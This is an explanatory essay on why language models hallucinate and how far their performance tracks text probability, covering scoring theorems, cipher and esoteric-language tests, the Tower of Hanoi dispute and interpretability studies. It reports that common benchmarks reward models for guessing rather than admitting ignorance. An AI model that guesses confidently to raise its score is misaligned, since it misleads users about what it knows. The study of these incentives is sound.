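Suppose that the model has memorised the answers to 80% of birthday questions, and that the other 20% are about people whose birthdays were missing from its training text. Suppose also that the training text always answers with a date. For the missing birthdays, the best a calibrated model can do is give each date a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model classifies every date for these people as invalid, including the right one. It therefore misclassifies 20% of the valid half of the test, or 10% of the whole test.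 Doubling this and subtracting 2/364 gives an error rate of at least 19.5%. The actual rate is 20% × 364/365, or 19.9%.

Alan Turing found a way to estimate the share of birthdays missing from a text by counting those that occur exactly once. If a text contains 1,000 birthday statements and 200 of them are about people whose birthdays occur only once, removing a statement at random has a 20% chance of leaving 999 that don't contain that person's birthday. The next statement from the same source therefore also has about a 20% chance of being about someone new.

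This leads to the paper's best-known result, that a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% of the birthday facts in its training text occur only once. The model may still have memorised every birthday it saw once. Their number matters because it indicates how many birthdays the model never saw.

The exact statement, Theorem 3, holds with a probability of at least 99%:

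err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the once-seen share, N is the number of training examples, and min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. With 100 million examples, the term containing N is about 1.5 percentage points, so a once-seen share of 20% guarantees an error rate of at least about 18% if δ is zero. With a million examples, that term is about 12 points, so the guaranteed minimum is much lower.

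The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, treats birthdays missing from the training data as if they were picked at random after training finished. It can do this because training can't depend on birthdays it never encountered. The model's verdicts on them are then no better than chance. The supplement also describes a calibrated model that nearly attains the bound. This model memorises every answer it has seen. For other questions, it says "I don't know" as often as the training text does and otherwise picks a date at random.

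Theorem 3 assumes that the answers are random and independent of one another, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that people ask about each fact as often as the training text mentions it. The error rate will be lower than the theorem suggests for a user who asks only about celebrities and higher for one who asks about their neighbours.

Training text mentions every country capital many times, so the share that appears only once is close to zero. The theorem therefore doesn't force any errors about capitals, though it doesn't rule them out. The bound is also low for spelling, because spelling follows patterns. A model trained on enough English can reject "Greatings" even if that misspelling never appeared in its training text, so its misclassification rate is low.

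A model can also make errors on things that follow a pattern if it represents them badly. In ten attempts to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" every time. The model receives the word as tokens such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", which makes the letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which writes reasoning text, spelled the word out and correctly counted one D.

Kalai and colleagues use the same explanation for invented book and article references. These are a harder case for the theory. Most publications appear in many places, so their once-seen share should be low, yet models have been notorious for making references up. The explanation may be right, but the theory didn't predict it, and one can attribute almost any error afterwards to either rare facts or a poor model.

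Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested this relationship by training very simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on facts about films. As the share of facts seen only once in training rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. This fits the bound, which subtracts miscalibration from that share, because miscalibration also rose.

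They then deliberately miscalibrated a small transformer, T5-Small, by repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in its training on invented biographies. Hallucinations fell by roughly 40% without any loss of accuracy, although a model with ordinary training kept getting more accurate. In two versions of GPT-2, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots, repeating examples late increased hallucinations, while repeating them early reduced hallucinations by 8–10%. The direction of the theory holds up well in these experiments, but they don't show how to reduce hallucinations in large models.

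The assumption that unseen facts are arbitrary also rules out scientific discovery. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) replace it with a "frontier" of unseen statements that the data make plausible but don't settle. If each frontier statement has a 50% chance of being true, a model that samples from the frontier will make, on average, one discovery per hallucination. They trained models to propose materials and DNA changes, and the models made more discoveries when their training data contained more facts that appeared only once. So some of the probability that a model gives to unseen statements is useful, at least if someone checks the statements.

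### Why post-training leaves the guesses in

These theorems are about pretrained models. Developers can use post-training to teach a model to say "I don't know", and to some extent they do. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, because most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. Guessing a stranger's birthday therefore scores better on average than saying "I don't know", since the guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. They examined ten popular tests and found only one that gave any credit for "I don't know", and even on that test the response could score lower than a fairly good answer containing falsehoods.

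The results of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test with 4,326 short factual questions, show how misleading this scoring can be. o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and gave no answer to the rest. By accuracy alone, o4-mini scores higher, despite making nearly four times as many errors. When both models were told to guess, GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher, with 21.8% against 20.2%. Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a model that finds nothing can still raise its accuracy by guessing.

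The traditional remedy is to penalise errors. Let a correct answer score 1, no answer 0 and a wrong answer −L. If the chance of being right is q, the expected score for answering is

q − L(1 − q)

This is above zero when q(1 + L) > L, so guessing pays only if

q > L/(1 + L)

With no penalty for wrong answers, any guess is worth making. With a penalty of 1 point, the confidence threshold for answering is 50%, with 3 it is 75%, and with 9 it is 90%. Giving partial credit for not answering has the same effect. If a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0.75 and a wrong answer earns nothing, answering gives a higher expected score only when confidence is above 75%.

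Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state how answers are scored, an approach they call an open rubric. A model can then guess when guessing is harmless and otherwise decline to answer. If the penalty for wrong answers were hidden, developers would have to choose one level of caution for every situation.

To find out whether scoring affects which techniques look worthwhile, they tried a simple consistency check on SimpleQA in February 2026. Each model answered a question twice, and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the system gave the first answer, and otherwise it gave none. With the scoring unstated, the results were:

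| Model | Correct without check | Correct with check | Wrong without check | Wrong with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check cut errors by about two-thirds for three of the models and by a third for Claude. It also reduced accuracy by 3 to 13 percentage points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a penalty of 1 per error, however, the check raises all four models' scores. GPT-5's, for instance, rises from 0.05 to 0.28.

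With open rubrics, the check improved every model's score at every penalty tested, including zero. The result at zero is a little less impressive because the instructions there forbid abstaining. The check therefore used a different prompt, which picked the better of the two answers, and accuracy rose by one or two points.

The experiment shows that accuracy scores can make a useful technique look bad. It didn't test whether different leaderboards would lead companies to release more cautious models. GPT-5-mini is some evidence that companies can already train for caution under the existing leaderboards, since it left 63% of the questions unanswered even though no penalty was mentioned. Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question.

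Models don't necessarily follow the threshold they are given. The four models in the experiment abstained more as the penalty rose, but without the consistency check, all four would have scored higher at penalties of 3 and 9 if they had never answered. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of smaller open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of abstentions from 20% to 91%. With this line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the share by 0.8 percentage points, although it should have risen or stayed the same. A model that often says "I abstain" may therefore be reacting to the wording rather than the stakes.

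### Whether hallucination is unavoidable

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) makes a much stronger claim, which doesn't depend on calibration or rare facts. It defines the truth as a computable function f that assigns exactly one correct output to every input, and counts any other output as a hallucination.

Their proof uses diagonalisation, which Georg Cantor invented to compare infinite sets. They list all the models of some kind, at every stage of their training, as h₀, h₁, h₂, …, and all possible inputs as s₀, s₁, s₂, …. They then define f(s₀) as anything other than h₀'s answer to s₀, f(s₁) as anything other than h₁'s answer to s₁, and so on, so every model gets at least one input wrong. If f(sᵢ) instead differs from the answers of all the models up to hᵢ, every model gets infinitely many inputs wrong.

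Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, add an argument from the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved that no program can decide this correctly in every case, so a model that always answers yes or no must be wrong about infinitely many programs. They conclude that a model free of hallucinations is mathematically impossible.

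Kalai and colleagues (2025) give a simple counterexample to the claim that hallucination is inevitable. A system that answers only from a database of known answers and a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know", never hallucinates. The impossibility proofs exclude this system only because they count "I don't know" as a wrong answer or don't allow it at all. In the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala (2025) said that post-training could in principle eliminate hallucinations.

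Reading the proofs as claims about ChatGPT has other problems. Diagonalisation constructs a truth f to contradict the listed models, so it doesn't show that any of them is wrong about real subjects such as geography or medicine. Since f is computable, some program that isn't on the list gets all of its answers right. Infinitely many errors can also be rare. A model that went wrong only on inputs longer than a million pages would make infinitely many errors, but no user would ever see one. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) takes a middle position. What counts as negligible depends on the use, though, because an agent that takes hundreds of steps has hundreds of chances to go wrong.

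The database with a calculator avoids errors by refusing almost everything, which makes it a poor chatbot. Kalai and colleagues cite other theoretical work in which models that generalise beyond their training text must either produce some invalid output or fail to cover the full range of valid output. So hallucination is avoidable, but nobody has proved that a model can avoid it and remain useful enough for users to accept. To withhold only its wrong answers, a model would need some way to identify them, and experiments are needed to find out whether models can do this.

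### What good prediction requires

The training objective that makes a model guess at missing birthdays also rewards it for working out what produced the text. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a machine that prints a 0, then a 1, then a 0 or 1 at random, and repeats this cycle forever. The machine has three hidden states, one for each position in the cycle, and a predictor sees only the digits.

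The best a predictor can do is to keep a probability for each hidden state and update these probabilities after every digit. The resulting list of probabilities is a belief state. This is a technical term, and a thermostat could have one. If b(s) is the probability of state s before the digit x appears, the new probability of state s′ is

b′(s′) = Σ_s b(s) · Pr(x, s′ | s) / Pr(x)

where Pr(x, s′ | s) is the chance that the machine prints x and moves to s′ when it is in s, and Pr(x) is the overall chance of x given the old belief state.

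Suppose a predictor starts reading at an unknown point and sees "01". The machine must be about to print its random digit, so the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If the predictor sees "10" instead, the 0 is equally likely to be the random digit or the fixed one, so the next digit is again equally likely to be 0 or 1.

If a 0 comes next in both cases, the digit after "010" is certain to be 0 and the digit after "100" is certain to be 1. A predictor that had stored only its probabilities for the next digit couldn't tell these cases apart. To keep predicting well, it has to distinguish any two histories that give different probabilities for later tokens, even when they give the same probabilities for the next one.

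Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on text from machines like this one and looked for the belief states in the networks' internal activity. For a machine called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens, the possible belief states form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. The researchers used linear regression to find a two-dimensional projection of the network's 64-dimensional activity that matched the belief states, and the same fractal appeared. It emerged gradually during training. The fractal disappeared when the researchers shuffled which belief states were paired with which inputs, so it is unlikely to be an artifact of the regression.

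Another machine prints two random digits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next token. The network represented such states differently, so it kept more than those probabilities. Distances between its internal representations closely matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) and matched distances between next-token probabilities much less well (R² = 0.31). The information about the belief states was spread over several layers, and the last layer alone didn't contain it.

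This is good evidence against the idea that a network trained on next-token prediction can represent only the next token, but much weaker evidence about chatbots. The machines had three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. A full belief state for ordinary language would need more dimensions than the network has, so a chatbot could hold at most a compressed version. The underlying theorem is about the best possible predictor, which no chatbot is, and it applies most directly to recurrent networks, which must carry forward everything they need from the past. A transformer can look back at earlier tokens, and Shai and colleagues call the implication for transformers "much less obvious".

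The hidden state also belongs to whatever produced the text, usually a person. A model can better predict which city a page will name as Australia's capital if it tracks the author's mistakes as well as the facts.

Finally, the researchers found belief states in the networks' activity but didn't test whether the networks used them to update their predictions. The experiments therefore show only that the networks meet the first of Millière and Buckner's two conditions for an internal model.

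## Experiments on whether performance follows the task or the probability of the text

Reversing a list of words takes the same steps whether the result is a sensible sentence or gibberish. A system that follows the steps should do about equally well in both cases, while one that relies on which words usually come next in English should do worse on the gibberish. Researchers can therefore study language models without looking inside them, by keeping the logic of a task fixed, changing how common its rules, wording or answer are, and seeing whether accuracy changes.

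The best-known experiments of this kind date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are for models that companies have since replaced. Researchers still use the design, and comparing the old results with newer ones shows which weaknesses have shrunk.

### Decoding ciphers

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued that a model trained mostly to predict the next token of internet text (autoregression) should show traces of this training even in tasks where probability is irrelevant. They predicted that models would do better on common tasks than on equally simple rare ones, and better when the correct answer is probable text. They expected the probability of the input to matter too, but less.

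The main example was the shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?". The most common shift on the internet is 13, because people in online forums use it to hide spoilers. It appears about 60 times as often as a shift of 2, although both are equally hard to decode by counting letters.

McCoy and colleagues took 100 ordinary sentences from a news site and asked GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, to decode them at each of the 25 possible shifts. The prompt named the shift and gave an example. GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 (the one Julius Caesar used) and 50% with a shift of 13. These are the three most common shifts. It decoded less than 3% at each of the other 22, including a shift of 2, although a person who can shift letters by one place and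 by three would be very unlikely to fail at two.

GPT-4's performance didn't exactly follow how common each shift was, since it did worse at a shift of 13 than at 1 or 3. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text may have differed from the web pages in which they counted the shifts.

The next experiment kept the shift at 13 and changed the sentences. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?", where each new word was as long as the one it replaced. Shuffling the middle of that new sentence gave "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" GPT-4 decoded 51% of the original sentences and 13% of the shuffled ones.

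Other simple tasks gave similar results for GPT-4:

| Common task or probable answer | Accuracy | Rare task or improbable answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join the first letters of a list of words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort them in reverse | 32% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |
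| Reverse words into a normal sentence | 97% | Reverse them into a shuffled one | 53% |

GPT-4 sorted numbers about as accurately in descending order (80%) as in ascending order (82%), and web pages mention these two orders about equally often. This suggests that reverse order is not harder in itself.

In one test, McCoy and colleagues replaced a single word in each sentence with a less likely one, then encoded the sentence and asked models to decode it. GPT-4 decoded the last word of "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" as "own". Across all the sentences, GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 both produced the likelier word more often than the correct one.

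Bayes' rule explains why a statistical system would do this:

P(text | cipher) ∝ P(cipher | text) × P(text)

The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate text fits the letters of the cipher, and the second how probable the text is in general. In this cipher, "own" becomes "bja" and "owl" becomes "bjy". Suppose a model decodes "bjy" imperfectly, so that the letters favour "owl" over "own" by only 20 to 1, and that "own" is 1,000 times as likely as "owl" after "a bridge of their". The odds are then 50 to 1 in favour of "own", the wrong answer. A perfect decoder would give "own" no chance of producing "bjy", so the second factor wouldn't matter. McCoy and colleagues claim only that the network's behaviour should look as if it calculated these two factors separately, not that it does so.

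When a model can extract less from the cipher, its answer depends more on how probable the output text is. At a shift of 13, GPT-4's answers differed from the correct sentence by an average of 3.4 single-character changes. At a shift of 10, the average was 68.4, and some of the answers were famous quotations, including the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech.

These results count against a general ability to use shift ciphers, because performance is good for shifts of 1 and 3 but not for 2. They don't show that language models can't learn that ability. McCoy and colleagues asked for answers directly, without reasoning text, and say they were testing what is harder for a model, not what is impossible.

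### What changed with reasoning models and tools

A year later, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on a preview version of o1, an OpenAI model post-trained to write reasoning text before answering. It did far better on the rare tasks. It scored 99.9% on joining the second letters of words, where GPT-4 had scored 3%.

o1 was still more accurate when the correct answer was more probable text. On the cipher test, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable. The difference between common and rare tasks reappeared when the researchers made the tasks harder, for example by having o1 sort words that all began with "i". o1 also produced far more reasoning text when it joined second letters than when it joined first letters, although its accuracy was practically the same.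 So even when a model scores near 100% on both a common and a rare task, it may need more reasoning for the rare one.

*Strategy-Induct* (2026) tested shift ciphers again and found that prompts setting out a strategy helped most with the less common shifts. It used models from 2024 and early 2025, so it doesn't show how large the cipher effect is in the models of late 2026. Other tests from 2026 apply the same design to different tasks, mostly with smaller or slightly older models.

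In *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026), models answer the same questions from a table of true facts and from an altered copy. If the altered copy puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the right answer is the one that follows from that location. Models mostly answered correctly from the altered table when they only had to read a single cell. On the hardest questions, GPT-5.4-Mini scored 77% with the true table and 58% with the altered one, while Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite scored 95% and 89%. *A Small-Scale System for Autoregressive Program Synthesis Enabling Controlled Experimentation* (2026) reports that GPT-5 got fewer small programs right when they were in an unusual form than when the same programs were in the expected form, even though it used more tokens on the unusual ones.

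The largest gap is in programming. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) gave models 80 short problems, such as adding two numbers or counting primes, to solve in various programming languages. The best models solved all 80 in Python. In five obscure languages invented as jokes or puzzles, no model solved more than 11%, even with the language's documentation in the prompt. GitHub has about 685,000 projects tagged as Python and about 2,000 tagged as Brainfuck, one of the five.

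Frequency can't explain all of the poor performance, because these languages are hard by design. Brainfuck has only eight commands, which move along a strip of memory and change one cell at a time, so even a simple program is long and easy to break. An experienced human programmer would also be much slower in Brainfuck than in Python. The experiment therefore changes both frequency and difficulty, while the comparison between shifts of 2 and 13 changes only frequency.

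Three months later, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) reported a similar test with agents that could save files, run programs and submit each solution up to three times. GPT-5.4 solved 79 of the 80 Brainfuck problems, compared with 2 when it had to answer in one go. It averaged 99.7% over four of the five languages.

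The best agents mostly wrote Python programs that printed Brainfuck instead of writing Brainfuck directly, though nobody had told them to. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 1,884-character Brainfuck program by hand, which failed. It then wrote a Python program that printed 24,500 characters of Brainfuck, which passed every test. When the researchers forbade this method, the number of problems solved fell from 79 to 29 for GPT-5.4 and from 64 to 27 for Opus.

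Whether GPT-5.4 shows competent use therefore depends on the test. It is still rather poor at writing Brainfuck directly, but it is excellent as an agent, because it can turn an unfamiliar task into a familiar one and check the result by running it. Its ability as an agent matters more to someone who needs working software, and it would be odd to say that this ability involves no grasp of the problem.

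### Correct definitions and wrong applications

Teachers often test whether a student understands a concept by asking for a definition. Mancoridis and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that this test can fail badly with language models. They use the term "keystone questions" for questions like this, where correct answers would normally be good evidence of understanding. A model shows "potemkin understanding" if it answers them correctly but then misapplies the concept. The name refers to the sham villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

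For example, a model might correctly explain the sunk-cost fallacy as continuing something only because one has already paid for it. When asked for an example, it might then describe someone who walks out of a dull film despite having paid for the ticket, which is the opposite of the fallacy.

Mancoridis and colleagues describe such failures as pervasive in the models they tested and conclude that researchers should re-examine widely used benchmarks. Their argument depends on the ability to define a concept and the ability to apply it going together much more closely in people than in models, so we may learn little about a model from an exam that works for people. People don't always apply what they can define, however, and many football fans who can explain the offside rule still misjudge an offside.

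Text frequency may explain part of the gap between defining a concept and using it. Thousands of textbooks define the sunk-cost fallacy in nearly the same words, whereas a model has to work out a new example. If so, a good definition is weak evidence that a model can use the concept, for the same reason that decoding a shift of 13 is weak evidence that it can decode a shift of 2.

In a related experiment with agents writing Brainfuck, Sharma and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a written description of the strategy that had worked for Opus. Sonnet solved only 12 of the 80 problems, the same number as without the description. It solved 64 when given a small library of working helper code that already implemented the hard part of the strategy.

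### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

A model's failure at a long task is harder to interpret, as a 2025 argument about the Tower of Hanoi puzzle showed. The player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee and colleagues (2025) at Apple gave this and other puzzles to reasoning models. They report that the models could solve it with a few discs, but their performance began to collapse at seven or eight. The researchers took this as a sign of a deeper limit on reasoning, since the same rule solves the puzzle for any number of discs.

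Critics suspected that the models had run out of room to write down the moves. The Apple team gave the good reply that the failures came much too early for this to be the cause. The eight-disc puzzle takes 255 moves, and the first wrong one typically came at around move 40.

A collapse in scores on larger Tower of Hanoi puzzles doesn't settle whether the models lacked the rule, because the chance of at least one error grows with the number of moves. If a model picks moves the same way in every puzzle, gets each one right 98% of the time and makes independent errors, it completes the three-disc puzzle (7 moves) in 87% of attempts and the seven-disc puzzle (127 moves) in only 8%.

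*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) tried to separate knowing the solution from writing it out. It asked several of the models for a short program that prints the 32,767 moves needed to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs. In preliminary tests, they did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens. A second reply, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), pointed out that some of the original puzzles had no solution.

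The critics were right that the original scores mix up several things. But their own test has a weakness of the kind McCoy and colleagues studied. The program for the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so a model could reproduce it from memory. A better test would change the rules so that the textbook program no longer works. Apple's finding still shows that the reasoning models of early 2025 couldn't reliably carry out a long procedure by writing every step, which is a real limit on competent use. It is weak evidence about whether they had an internal model of the puzzle.

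### New problems in 2026

Results from the autumn of 2026 make it very hard to defend a strong version of the view that language models do well only on tasks their training text prepared them for, though any of the results above could suggest it.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small, unfamiliar games whose rules a player has to infer by playing (Sharma et al.). When the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) launched it in March with the report *ARC-AGI-3*, humans could solve every game and the best models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

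A high score on this test is good evidence of competent use, since a player can't look up the rules. It is also indirect evidence of an internal model, because a player who has worked out what the objects do needs some way to keep track of them. The test also involves a little grounding, since the system acts and sees what happens, though only inside a game. The difference between 70.3% and 100% comes from the surrounding software rather than the model, much like the difference that tools made with Brainfuck.

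*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished physics research calculations collected from specialists. A typical one would take a world expert up to about a day. In one problem, the solver starts from a published calculation about a black hole in five dimensions and has to find the answer in four. The solver must adapt the equations, which have no exact solution, and then solve them numerically without making errors at the points where the equations break down.

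GPT-6 Astra, working as an agent that could search the web and run programs, got 49 of the 50 final answers right. The researchers had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when the specialists checked, they found the errors in their own solutions. The problem it missed, which no other model solved either, gives a curve and asks for an equation that would produce it.

Chandra and colleagues describe these problems as "turn-the-crank" research, in which known techniques extend a known result. Some of the specialists had used AI to help solve their own problems. Without web search, Astra solved 46, although many of the problems depend on formulas from papers that it could no longer look up. It has probably memorised much of the literature. A physicist with the same memory would also have an enormous advantage, but would still need to adapt the formulas correctly, as Astra did.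 Chandra and colleagues add that, in their experience, agents are much weaker at choosing interesting problems or switching to an easier one when they get stuck.

The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is further from anything in the training text. The conjecture concerns systems of equations in clock arithmetic, where each equation fixes the difference between two unknowns. It states that even if some choice of values satisfies 99% of the equations, finding values that satisfy 1% of them is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would also solve a large class of famously difficult problems. On October 6, OpenAI released a proof by one of its models. Like the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that followed in November, it came with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

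Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. Moshkovitz's first reaction was that the model's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test", where a code is a systematic way of encoding information. After studying the proof with colleagues for several weeks, Moshkovitz still saw the new code as the main innovation and called it "Hadamard with a noise test", after a classical code. So the model built something new partly from known ideas, as mathematicians usually do.

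The model could not have retrieved this proof, because nobody had written one. According to Aaronson, OpenAI tried about 4,000 open problems and released 372 results, so the model failed on most of them. The failures matter for estimating how often the model will succeed, but one such proof is enough to show that it can produce new mathematics.

Moshkovitz found the write-up impossible to read without help from AI, and many of its citations were irrelevant. The model had solved a famous problem but explained the solution badly, which is the reverse of potemkin understanding, where a model explains a concept well but uses it badly. In people, the abilities to use and explain ideas tend to go together, which is why the word "understanding" covers both. For models it is safer to test them separately.

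These results refute the idea that a system trained to predict text can only repeat or lightly rearrange what it has read. They are not evidence for or against conscious understanding, and they do not affect Searle's argument, which already assumes that the system gives perfect answers.

### Why competent models can still be sensitive to probability

The owl example shows how both sets of findings can be true. Suppose a better model reads the cipher so accurately that the letters "bjy" favour "owl" by 100,000 to 1 instead of 20 to 1. Based on the rest of the sentence, "own" is still 1,000 times as likely as "owl", but the model now gives the wrong word a probability of only about 1%. Its preference for probable text is as strong as before but now rarely determines its answer.

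On this account, probability should matter most when a task is hard enough to leave the model uncertain. McCoy and colleagues found this pattern when they gave o1 harder lists to sort. Tools reduce the effect further. For example, an agent can write a Python program that generates Brainfuck code, so it only has to write common text itself, and running the program exposes many of the remaining mistakes. Post-training can also help by making correct calculations more probable.

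The old pattern may still appear in the physics test. In one problem, Claude Opus 5.5 used the starting values from a related paper, although the prompt gave different ones. It didn't make this mistake without web access. On the black hole problem, two weaker models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, used the published formulas for five dimensions when the question was about four. Chandra and colleagues didn't measure how probable the wrong answers were, and a hurried physicist could make the same mistakes. But they resemble the answer "own" for "owl", in that a familiar version replaced the one in the question. A model's work is therefore worth checking when a task differs from a well-known one in a single detail, even if the model is very good.

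## What inspection of the network shows

Performance tests do not show how a network arrives at its answers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by studying the network's activity, which is the lists of numbers it calculates in each layer as it turns the context into probabilities for the next token. They can read information out of this activity, or change it and see how the output changes.

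### Reading the activity and changing it

Suppose that researchers want to know whether a network registers that a text is about France. They run it on thousands of texts, half of them about France, and save the numbers from one layer each time. They then train a much simpler program, called a probe, to tell the two groups apart from these numbers alone. A linear probe calculates

score = w · x + b

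where x is the list of numbers, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The dot means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results. A positive score stands for France. If the probe also gets new texts right, the activity contains the information.

A probe may be able to read the country from the network's activity even if the network doesn't use that information, in which case changing it would not change the output. A complicated probe could also learn to infer the country itself from traces of the words in the activity. Linear probes are too simple to do much of this, so their successes are stronger evidence that the network has already worked out the country.

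To test whether the network uses the information, researchers leave the text alone and change the numbers so that they represent, say, Italy instead of France. If the network now gives Rome as the capital instead of Paris, it was relying on the representation. The output has to change to the answer that fits the new country, because almost any large change to the numbers will affect the output somehow.

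The classic example is a series of experiments on the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. A move in Othello is legal only if it traps the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. A single move can flip discs in several directions, so the list of moves doesn't directly show which colour is on a square.

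The model nevertheless proposed almost only legal moves. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) reports that this was true even after an opening that the researchers had removed from the training data, along with the quarter of all possible games that follow from it. Linear probes were poor at identifying which squares were black and which were white, but more complex probes misclassified as few as 1.7% of squares.

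Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler description. They trained linear probes that could tell almost perfectly whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Describing discs this way suits a model that has to produce both players' moves, because the rule for a legal move is then the same for both.

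They then changed the activity at every layer:

x′ = x + αp

Here p is the direction that stands for a fact such as "this square is mine", and α sets the strength of the push. The model's predicted moves switched to ones legal on the altered board, including moves illegal on the real one. This result satisfies both of Millière and Buckner's conditions for an internal model, and it refutes the claim that next-token training can't produce one. But an Othello board has only 64 squares, and even there the model seemed to rely less on its internal board near the end of the game, perhaps because simpler shortcuts work when few moves remain.

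### How Claude plans a rhyme

Commercial models are much larger, and researchers often don't know in advance what to look for. Most units in these models respond to several unrelated things. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by training a second network to imitate much of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The second network uses 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at once, and many of them correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas or a rhyming sound. For a given prompt, the researchers graph how the active features affect one another and the output.

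The graph describes the imitation, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. The researchers test it by changing the features' activity in Claude itself. In one example, Claude had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which helped to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, Claude answered "Sacramento".

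They also asked Claude for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". One might expect a text predictor to improvise until the last word and only then look for a rhyme. The graph showed something else:

1. The word "it" at the end of the first line activates features for words that rhyme with it.
2. At the line break, before Claude has produced any of the second line, these features activate others for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit".
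3. In the middle of the line, the "rabbit" features activate features for comparisons, which make the word "like" more probable.
4. At the end of the line, the "rabbit" features make "rabbit" itself more probable.

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Claude wrote a different line that ended in "habit". Suppressing them at other points didn't change the ending. The researchers also inserted "rabbit" or "green" into the plans for 25 other poems, and Claude ended the line with the inserted word 70% of the time. For example, after they inserted "green" into a poem about a bot "whose responses were never flawed", Claude described the bot as one "who tried to be helpful and green".

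Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. Claude may have improvised the others, or the replacement model they used to study it may have lacked the features that represent planned words.

A system that produces one token at a time can therefore prepare for much later tokens. A researcher on the project gives a smaller example in a comment on Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*. A model describing someone who studies the stars as "an astronomer" can't reliably choose "an" over "a" without some information about the next word. We would expect this from the theory of belief states.

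### A circuit for "I don't know"

Lindsey and colleagues also found part of the mechanism that determines whether Claude answers a factual question. Without the chat format, Claude completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". Pretraining rewards this kind of guess about an unknown name. In the chat format, Claude responded with an apology and a statement that it had no record of such a person.

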